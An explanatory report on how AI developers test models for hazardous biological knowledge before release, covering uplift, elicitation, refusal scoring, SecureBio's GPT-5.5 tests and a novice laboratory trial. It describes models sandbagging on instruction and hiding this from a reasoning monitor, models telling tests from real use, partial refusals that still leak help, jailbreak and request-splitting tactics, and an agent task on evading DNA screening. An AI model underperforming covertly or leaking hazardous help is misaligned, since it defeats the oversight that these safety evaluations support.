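# Testing AI Models for Hazardous Knowledge Before Release, With and Without a Dedicated Safety Team

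## What the testing involves and what a safety team does

Many AI developers test large language models for hazardous knowledge before releasing them. Hazardous knowledge is information or skill in a model that could materially help someone cause mass harm, for example by making a biological or chemical weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack. This testing is a young practice and still largely voluntary. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies on such testing in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that companies began publishing these policies in September 2023 and that twelve had done so by December 2025.

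Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much of the work happens inside the developers. They staff it in different ways. Some have a dedicated safety team, which is separate from the teams that build and sell the model and whose main job is to assess and reduce its risks. Others rely on distributed safety work, in which the teams that build the model assess its risks themselves. Both kinds of developer may also bring in outside testers, either individuals or organizations.

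### Where the knowledge comes from

A model can learn something about weapons even if its developer never sets out to teach it. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, including virology papers and descriptions of software flaws. Much of this material is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve good or bad ends. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, notes that systems that write working code also help create malware.

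O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing hazardous text from training data keeps a model from learning hazardous knowledge. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which a keyword filter had removed about 8 per cent of the documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions that stand in for bioweapons knowledge, and their general abilities did not suffer. Further training on as many as 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of biothreat-related text restored little of the missing knowledge. However, these models are small by current standards, and they could still use hazardous information when given it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering is therefore a promising safeguard, but filtered models still need testing. It is sensible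 to presume that a model trained on unfiltered text has some hazardous knowledge, and the open questions are how much it has, how usable that knowledge is, and who could use it.

### From a threat to a test

Real examples contain details that nobody should publish, so this section uses an invented one. A developer worries that its new model will help pranksters make elaborate crop circles in farmers' wheat.

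A threat model is more specific than a topic such as "crop circles", because it identifies an actor, a goal and the obstacle between them. For example, three friends with no surveying experience and a few hundred pounds might want to lay out a hundred-metre design in one night. They can easily buy rope and boards, but they can't set out accurate geometry in the dark. This is the bottleneck a model would have to remove. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, outlines a real counterpart in which a small group has at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and is held back mainly by specialised laboratory technique.

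Next the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Here the threshold might be that beginners with the model finish the design about as reliably as a practised crew. Testers measure the model's contribution as uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the other resources they have, such as the internet. The result depends heavily on what those other resources include. OpenAI's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, used the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline. A developer can instead measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already available models and tools make possible, so the baseline rises whenever anyone releases a new model or tool. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, described problems with both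 approaches in its report on thresholds. A fixed baseline can handicap a careful developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, while a moving one can allow "risk creep". For example, six releases might each help the pranksters only slightly more than the last, so that none crosses the threshold on its own, but by the sixth anyone could make the design in the wheat.

Now come the tests themselves. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do in a hazardous field, as distinct from what it is willing to do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common approaches, which differ a good deal in cost:

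- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. It runs mostly on automated question sets and takes days. If the new model is worse at geometry than one that has been on the market for a year without incident, the crop-circle developer can probably stop there.
- A bottleneck assessment goes at the barrier directly. Surveyors write fifty questions on setting out large figures with rope and pegs, including some on what to do when the figure refuses to close. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the early findings look bad.
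- A threat simulation has people attempt something close to the whole job. Two groups of beginners go out on a sports field at dusk, one with the model and one with only the internet. No other approach measures uplift so directly, but it is expensive enough that the Forum suggests running such studies periodically, and not for every model.

A good biology test question can itself be hazardous, so test writers often use proxies, which are harmless questions on related knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) withheld 122 sensitive biosecurity questions from its public set, and two models scored about as well on those as on the published ones. This is decent evidence that proxies track a model's hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers.

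### Capability against refusal

Developers train most released models to decline dangerous requests. A refusal test checks whether a model declines them and still answers harmless ones. It does not measure capability, though people often read the result as if it did.

Suppose the crop-circle developer puts its fifty questions to the version of the model that customers will get. The model refuses thirty and answers sixteen of the remaining twenty correctly, for a score of 16. Beginners with the internet average 25, so the model appears to be no help to a prankster. Then a tester runs a version with the trained refusals removed and the filters switched off. It scores 39, one short of the professional surveyors' average of 40, which shows that the refusals and filters had hidden the model's knowledge of the geometry.

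Which number should count depends on how hard it is for a user to get past the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum said that even poorly resourced actors can do so through jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) or basic fine-tuning (a little further training), which is why some developers maintain "low-refusal" versions purely for testing. The case for counting the low-refusal result is even stronger for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, alter and run. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed earlier attempts to make such models resist tampering and found that attackers could consistently undo the protections within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A developer also cannot recall a downloaded copy.

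*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) shows that a model can refuse to share hazardous knowledge that remains in its parameters. Its method trains a model to give the hazardous answer when its reply begins with a special marker and to refuse when the marker is absent. A tester who never inserted the marker would record repeated refusals and might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. The paper presents the method as one of several layers of protection and acknowledges the danger if somebody gets around the marker.

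Removing refusals is only the first step in elicitation, in which testers try to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. With a drawing program and ten tries at each question, the crop-circle model's score may rise from 39 to 45. The Frontier Model Forum's advice is to match the effort that the relevant adversary could realistically manage, which for three friends making crop circles would not include renting a data centre. Elicitation techniques improve after release, so test results become outdated. OpenAI's framework accordingly treated any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared included an intention to elicit full capability, which is worrying because a low score is close to worthless if testers made little effort to elicit a higher one.

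The model's own behavior can also make test results unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected before release.

### From a score to a release decision

Whether 39 out of 50 is a bad result depends on the criteria the developer wrote down beforehand. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would "rule out" a worrying ability and which would "rule in" one. In their worked example, human novices score 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test, and a model scoring below that is strong evidence that it lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score calls for further testing, because picking the right answer is easier than doing the work and the score is therefore only minor evidence that the model has the skill.

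If the crop-circle developer set its rule-out line at the beginners' score of 25 before testing, the score of 39 means it has failed to rule the ability out. A developer that chose the line after seeing the 39 could set it at 40 and claim to have ruled the ability out. The Frontier Model Forum is lukewarm about registering plans in advance because testers often discover flaws in a test only while running it. That is a fair point about new methods, but a developer can change the plan and record why.

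Even an honest score of 39 doesn't predict whether the friends will manage to flatten any wheat, because the quiz doesn't test whether they can find a field or keep quiet in it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. The report adds that, for real weapons, it remains difficult to judge how far material barriers still hold people back. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices, although they had not shown that the models would.

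Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and restricted access. They need separate tests on the product as users will encounter it. A tester might pose as a groundsman, or split the request for a crop circle into a dozen innocent questions about circles and string, which tests built on single questions would miss. Business Standard described an Anthropic paper of November 2026 that recommended simulating whole conversations and failing a model that gives an inappropriate response at any point. The paper also recommended that developers count needless refusals, since a model can become safer but less useful if it turns away people with harmless requests, such as someone marking out a running track.

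The developer then has to say how good the safeguards must be, and developers are often vague about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon's policy 25 per cent on this point because Amazon promised to evaluate its safeguards but left out the criteria for deciding whether they were sufficient.

Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, release it with stronger safeguards or to a limited group, delay it, or drop it. For the crop-circle model, a reasonable choice might be to keep the weights private and offer the model through the company's own servers with a filter running.

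### Safety frameworks and system cards

Two kinds of document let outsiders follow this work. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on thresholds, tests, safeguards and who decides. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a particular model on its tests and safeguards. Outsiders can compare the two to check whether what the developer reports doing matches what it promised.

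The frameworks differ in what they include. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and some provision on accountability in all twelve. These counts cover only what companies wrote, and their conduct may differ.

System cards frequently omit basic details of method, according to McCaslin and colleagues, who propose 28 criteria to fix this. A card should state, among other things, which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, how people performed on the same test, and how long the developer had to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body that vouches for it. The criteria cover only reporting, so a company could meet all of them with a bad test, but readers could then tell that the test was bad.

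### What "having a safety team" can mean

If the crop-circle developer announces that it has a safety team, it might mean that it employs surveyors with the skill to write questions that a bluffer gets wrong. It might mean that testing has protected time and budget, including computing power, access to the near-final model, and two weeks before launch that no product manager can take back. Or it might mean that someone who does not answer to the product side has the authority to delay, restrict or stop a release because of a test result.

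A company can have skill, time or authority without the other two. Skilled testers who receive a model on Friday for a Monday launch don't have enough time, and McCaslin and colleagues describe both in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure. With two weeks, the same testers may write an excellent report, but they can't stop an executive from launching anyway if they have no authority over the release. A board that can veto a launch but has no skilled testers has only a quiz score on which to base its decision.

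A developer does not strictly need a dedicated safety team to test its models or block a release. It could hire testers by the week, reserve time for testing in its launch schedule, and give its board the veto. According to METR, Magic, a developer of coding models, made its engineering team responsible for running the coding tests that trigger its safety policy and for telling the company's leadership and board immediately if a model passed the thresholds. NVIDIA, by contrast, described separate risk teams with the authority to intervene in launch decisions.

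Most of the largest developers nonetheless keep their assessment teams apart from their development teams, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and some also separate the people who assess from the people who decide. The reasoning is that technical experts judge more freely when they are not directly under project pressure, and that one accountable decision-maker is better than responsibility spread so thinly that nobody holds it. This is plausible, but the Forum is the companies' own association, and it describes their practice without comparing results. A drawback of the arrangement is that assessors who are kept out of the decision cannot stop a release.

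### What counts as adequate testing

An organisation chart therefore settles rather little. A fairer standard looks at the testing itself, and it applies equally to a developer with fifty safety staff and to one with none:

1. The tests address a stated threat, with an actor and a bottleneck, and not merely a worrying subject.
2. They draw out the model's real ability. At a minimum, refusals and filters do not depress the score, and testers try about as hard as the adversary would.
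3. Other people can check them, either from the published account or through an independent body that has seen the sensitive parts.
4. The result can change the release decision. Somebody has the authority to act on a bad score, and it arrives early enough to act on.

The fourth condition is the hardest to verify from outside. Companies publish system cards with the models they release, so if a bad test result stops a release, there may be no public record of it. A long run of approvals also looks the same whether the company based its decisions on the tests or ignored them.

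## SecureBio's one-week test of GPT-5.5

In April 2026, shortly before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, a week to test two versions of the model. SecureBio published its methods, scores and doubts. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *SecureBio AI* that the group's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025 and had focused on testing whether a model meaningfully expands someone's ability to do harm, not only whether it knows biology.

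From 2 to 9 April, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during its development. OpenAI switched off the filters that ordinarily block hazardous biology questions but left in place the refusals it had trained into the model. SecureBio designed and ran the tests, and OpenAI decided on the release.

### The knowledge tests

SecureBio put four sets of questions to the more recent checkpoint.

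| Test | What the questions cover | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 322 questions, some with images, on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses | 52.0% | none |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Practical methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | none |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Laboratory work on a few pathogens that an expert panel considered especially worrying | 64.7% | 0.1% |
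| World Class Bio (WCB) | 96 open questions on rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

A score of 52 per cent on VCT is very good because the marking is harsh. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a later model, each VCT question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. Scoring is exact-match, so a model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one.

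The crop-circle developer could write a question in the same style, such as "The circle did not close. Which of these could be the cause?", followed by five statements about stretched rope, a peg that moved and so on. Each statement is either true or false, so there are 32 possible answers, and a random guess is right 1 time in 32. With ten statements, it is right 1 time in 1,024. On WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the early benchmark from 2024, each question has four options and one right answer, so a random guess is right 1 time in 4.

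Exact-match scoring also penalises partial knowledge heavily. On a five-statement question, someone who judges each statement correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 59 per cent of the time. A score of 52 per cent on such questions would mean judging about 88 per cent of the statements correctly. OpenAI's card gives the average for 36 virology experts as 22.1 per cent, which would mean about 74 per cent. These conversions are rough because real questions vary in length and errors tend to cluster.

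The format can even hide progress between models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared two ways of marking the virology test. When OpenAI asked its models o1 and o3 to pick a single correct answer, both scored 59 per cent. When SecureBio later required the complete set of correct answers, o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44 per cent. The question sets differed slightly, but the most likely explanation is that scores on the easier version had reached a ceiling. WMDP now has a similar problem, since GPT-6 Astra scored 84.8 per cent on it in one of OpenAI's tests.

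SecureBio placed GPT-5.5 at the 100th percentile of human experts on all four tests, meaning that it outscored them. However, experts often answered only a subset of the questions, and one expert who answered just two questions on World Class Bio did beat the model. The comparison also covers only exam performance. Testing whether a high-scoring model would help somebody at a laboratory bench requires a trial with people.

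### What a refusal does to a score

How testers count refused questions can change a score a lot. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 49 of the other 70 right. It scores 49 per cent if testers count refusals as wrong, 70 per cent if they exclude them, and 79 per cent if they assume the model knew the answers it refused to give.

SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" scores exclude questions the model refused. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 refused about 16 per cent of the questions and scored 57.2 per cent on the rest, ahead of GPT-5.5. If refusals count as wrong, GPT-5.4 drops to about 48 per cent and falls behind GPT-5.5, which refused so few questions that it scores above 50 per cent under either method.

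Leaving refusals out can skew the scores, because models don't refuse at random. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 on HPCT, but it refused over 90 per cent of the questions. Its score is therefore based only on the rest, which were presumably the least hazardous.

In its own tests, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer to get a conservative upper bound. One of these tests has 60 questions on practical know-how relevant to biological threats, and OpenAI set a warning line at the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. GPT-6 Astra was below that line before the adjustment for refusals, at 63.3 per cent, and above it afterwards, at 90.0 per cent.

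A later release provided a check on this. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved life-science organisations that has the same parameters as Astra but refuses less. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it refused 9.4 per cent of the questions on what appears to be the same test, compared with Astra's 29.2 per cent. Its unadjusted score was 78.3 per cent, 15 points above Astra's. OpenAI had added no training data, so Astra already had the knowledge behind those extra points. Rosalind's adjusted score was 85.0, which suggests that Astra's adjusted score of 90.0 was slightly too high.

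### Refusals that contained answers

SecureBio also ran BioTIER, a refusal test of 542 prompts that experts sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. GPT-5.5 answered harmless prompts about as readily as GPT-5.4 did and refused fewer of the harmful ones. But GPT-5.4 was tested with its filters and GPT-5.5 without any, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how the released model would do.

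SecureBio learned more from testing GPT-5.5 as an agent, meaning a model that works through a job in steps using software tools. SecureBio's ABC-Bench consists of three tasks: designing DNA fragments, designing fragments that evade DNA suppliers' screening, and programming a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three and outperformed the median expert, though it set no records and sometimes lost marks for indenting code incorrectly. ABLE consists of nine tasks from a protein-design project that require the agent to choose and operate specialised biological AI tools. GPT-5.5 refused most of these tasks so often that SecureBio could say little about its ability.

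However, many of the refusals were only partial. On ABC-Bench, the model partly or completely refused in 23 per cent of its attempts at the screening task, but it typically still submitted a partly correct answer. On ABLE's planning task, it made a refusal statement in every run, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original.

In the crop-circle example, a comparable model would decline to help with trespassing but offer to explain how to lay out a hundred-metre design on your own lawn. The three friends would then use that explanation in the wheat field.

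When GPT-5.5 states a refusal but still gives a partial answer, a grader that looks for refusal language would record the run as safe. SecureBio's corrected ABLE scores leave out these runs because they exclude any run containing a refusal statement, even one that earned marks. The uncorrected scores count the partial answers, but genuine refusals lower those scores. Neither score measures how much help the model gave while refusing. To find that out, someone who knows enough biology to recognise a useful answer has to read the transcripts.

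### Twenty-two hours of conversation

Three SecureBio scientists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking to the two checkpoints. They tested how readily the model answered risky questions and how extensive its knowledge was.

GPT-5.5 usually discussed concepts but withheld practical detail. The scientists thought this would limit how much it helped novices, but that it might still help experienced people by pointing out bottlenecks and research directions. In some cases, making a request sound more innocent weakened the model's refusal. In one exchange, it offered to help "if your goal is legitimate" and then continued without checking whether it was.

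The conversations also revealed abilities that a question set would probably miss. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study, so it could not have looked up the answer. It also misread a published paper and defended its mistake until the scientist pointed it out.

Seven hours per scientist is a small sample, and another three scientists might have formed different impressions. But conversation lets a tester follow up on an odd answer, and there is a good case for using it more in testing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) covers tests of what a model is inclined to do, and one of its main criticisms is that developers rely too much on single prompts. People extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*,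 quotes the company's warning that a model which copes with the first message "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Cisco's results, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, support this. Across 15 leading models, attacks succeeded between 2 and 65 per cent of the time with a single prompt and between 8 and 88 per cent over several turns.

Hiring enough scientists to have thousands of conversations would be impractical. Anthropic recommends simulated conversations, in which, according to Business Standard, a second AI model plays the user and reacts to each reply, so the conversation can develop differently every time. An AI judge then grades the result. Anthropic acknowledges that these judges make mistakes. One of its examples, which fits GPT-5.5 rather well, is that a judge may pass a response because it includes a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. The company recommends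 checking the judges against human experts, so the method still needs biologists, but fewer of them.

Anthropic also argues that a flat refusal is rarely the right response in biology. It wants a model to engage with legitimate requests but withhold the operational details. GPT-5.5 took roughly this approach, but SecureBio's transcripts show how easily it can still reveal some of those details.

### What the week left out

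The biggest gap in the test was resistance to determined misuse. SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak the model, and said it was unsure whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user. It also could not test the product as customers would encounter it, because the filters were off, or see everything the model could do, because the trained refusals were still on. A longer test would have had both of these limits too unless OpenAI had supplied different versions of the model.

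The scores also rest on the assumption that GPT-5.5 was trying to do well. OpenAI later instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.5 held back in April, but OpenAI admitted that it would probably be unable to reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

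SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.5's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". This is worrying, but the conclusion includes no pass or fail verdict and no recommendation for what the developer should do next.

The GPT-5.5 system card has sections on SecureBio's evaluation, a biology test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find ways past the safeguards. The card was public by 24 April, at most fifteen days after SecureBio's access ended. In it, OpenAI (2026) described the model's safeguards as its strongest to date. Strong safeguards are a sensible response to SecureBio's conclusion, but they aren't evidence that the conclusion changed anything, because OpenAI may well have settled on the same safeguards before the test began.

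### The tests of later models

OpenAI and SecureBio fixed some of these problems within months. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers OpenAI's next flagship, which went to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. This time SecureBio also had a "railfree" version, with neither trained refusals nor filters. The ordinary version refused the DNA-screening task outright, while the railfree version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded. It used a known method that evades a commercial screening program but would be inconvenient for a criminal to carry out.

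SecureBio also ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol after the limited release, when the first customers already had the model. The model answered 99 per cent of the safe prompts but did badly on the high-risk ones, refusing only 66 per cent, while the best models refuse over 90 per cent.

SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, more broadly than GPT-5.5, using an ordinary checkpoint, a railfree one and two configurations with safeguards. Astra scored 57.8 per cent on the virology test VCT, the highest SecureBio had recorded. Its HPCT score was about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's and its World Class Bio score was lower, but its railfree version did better than Sol at rebuilding biological AI tools from published papers. OpenAI ran the virology questions itself and got 55.8 per cent, or 63.1 per cent with refusals counted as correct. All three virology figures are legitimate, but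 quoting one without saying how the testers got it could make Astra look better or worse by several points.

### What a reader needs to know

On 30 October, eight weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's results in the system card. Infobae reported that OpenAI lowered Astra's score on World Class Bio from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent because Astra could search the web during the test and the comparison models could not. Readers could not have spotted this small error without knowing which tools each model had.

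STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist of such details. Besides the model version and the active safeguards, a reader who wants to check a figure like GPT-5.5's 52.0 per cent needs to know:

- how many questions there were, with at least one example, and what counted as a correct answer;
- who wrote the marking criteria, and how anyone checked an automated grader;
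- which prompts and tools the testers used, how many times they ran the test, and how much the scores varied;
- who the human experts were, and whether they took the same test under the same conditions;
- what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether anyone involved disagreed with it.

SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 does well on several of these. It identifies the checkpoint, states that the filters were off, gives refusal rates and margins of error, and bases each knowledge score on at least ten runs. Two of STREAM's authors work at SecureBio, which may help explain this.

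Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three of the developers' own reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found gaps in all three. They scored each biology or chemistry test separately, counting a criterion if the report met it at least partly. The best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Claude report, and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the conditions under which the developer would have abandoned its conclusion.

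Google DeepMind's report left out expert scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved somewhat. The same results looked much more alarming when Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, because Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more.

These marks are a little unfair to the companies, since all three reports came out before STREAM did. Some criteria also called for subjective judgement, and all three reviewers had helped write the standard. But they chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, and other companies had published too little to mark. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in one or more of the reports, so the developers could improve a good deal by copying one another.

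### What a developer without biologists could buy

A developer with engineers but no biologists could commission almost everything SecureBio did that week: the questions, the expert comparisons, the agent tasks, the conversations and a written report. Its engineers would have to supply a version of the model with the filters off and, judging by the June test, another with the refusals removed.

Organisations other than SecureBio could also supply this kind of testing. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which two consulting firms gave one unnamed model 1,010 open-ended prompts. Fifteen outside experts in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations each rated between 200 and 400 of the answers for accuracy, completeness and danger to the public, among other things. The firms chose this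 laborious approach because, they argue, multiple-choice tests show whether an answer is right but not whether it adds anything to an ordinary search. The pilot showed that the method is workable, but not that the ratings predict harm.

A cheaper option for testing refusals alone is the public index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced on 1 December. It scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, including under common adversarial techniques, but does not measure what they know about biology.

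Engineers can also do some of the checking themselves. While reading transcripts of a protein test, OpenAI noticed that some versions of Astra had inferred how many of the five candidates were correct. A variable name in the test software revealed the number because it included "single_true", a flaw that anyone who can read code could have caught.

The judgement needed to act on the results is harder to buy than the testing. Someone at the developer has to turn "a critical biosecurity consideration" into a filter setting, a restricted release or a delay. That person needs enough biology, or a good enough adviser, to tell whether a filter stops dangerous questions or only offensive ones. The developer also needs someone to follow up after the testers leave. SecureBio gave the April checkpoint 53.2 per cent on World Class Bio, but its June report implies a score of about 59 per cent for GPT-5.5.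 Either the model or the test conditions had changed, and a developer relying on the first report would need someone to notice the difference and ask why.

An outside tester also cannot delay a launch. SecureBio found the weak refusals in GPT-5.6 Sol only after the first organisations had access. To get that result before giving them access, OpenAI would have had to schedule the test earlier or delay the launch.

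## The laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting the kind of laboratory work that virology exams test only through questions. Half of them could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran the trial, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

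This was a randomised controlled trial, the method medicine uses to test drugs. Participants are assigned to groups at random, so a later difference between the groups should come from either the treatment or luck, and statisticians can calculate how likely luck alone would be to produce a difference that large. In an uplift trial, the treatment is access to a model.

### Eight weeks at the bench

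Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the trial randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The internet group worked on laptops that blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines.

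The five tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but none used a dangerous organism, and the products of one task were not used in the next. The organisers stated each goal but gave no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions.

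Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed samples did not know which group had produced them. After the trial ended, the team lowered the pass mark for one task because it had supplied too little material for the original mark to be realistic. It made this change before learning who was in which group.

### What the two groups managed

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about three times in four.

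Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on each task. The success rates below follow from the differences and ratios they published.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA in a sample | 6.6% | 10.4% |
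| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was significant, with 79.7 per cent of the model group succeeding compared with 62.5 per cent of the other group. This suggests the model may have helped, but with several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

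The model group had a more consistent advantage in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the model group. So the models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further, without helping more of them finish in eight weeks.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

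A trial with too few people can miss a real effect. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If models doubled the completion rate from 6 to 12 per cent, then in groups of 77, about five people would finish without a model and about nine with one. Chance typically moves each of those counts by two or three people.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that doubling, each group needs roughly this many people:

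(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.12 − 0.06)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures the random variation in the results. The last term is the square of the difference, so detecting a small effect requires many participants. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. This reduces the requirement to about 280 participants per group, but their groups had 76 and 77. They calculated that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

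The team expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. The tasks turned out much harder than the pilot work suggested, which left the trial with less statistical power than planned. Outsiders also expected more success than the trial found. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues give the forecasts as 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them.

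The trial's 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. This range excludes the 15-point gain the forecasters expected, but includes a six-point gain, which would be a doubling from 6 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virus builders under these conditions, but it provides little evidence about subtler effects.

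After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the true effect is positive at 85.5 per cent. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the team chose it after the fact, but it uses far more of the data than comparing the nine people who finished. A modest uplift is the most likely reading, though it remains quite possible that there is none.

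### How a model can beat the experts and barely help a beginner

The models in the trial had already done very well on written tests. One of the trial's senior authors notes, in an account published by METR (2026), that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Language models also helped novices with biology work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of such tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

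These findings don't contradict the laboratory result, because the expert who wrote each question had already done much of a beginner's work by noticing the problem, describing it in the right terms and leaving out irrelevant details. For example, people making a crop circle in the dark may not notice that the circle hasn't closed, but they would learn this from a quiz question that asked why it didn't close.

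A beginner also struggles to recognise a bad answer. In the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who had models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. This was the only task on which the model group did slightly worse.

Some of the difficulty was in physical skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination and judging their health by eye, which are easier to learn by watching somebody than by reading a description. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

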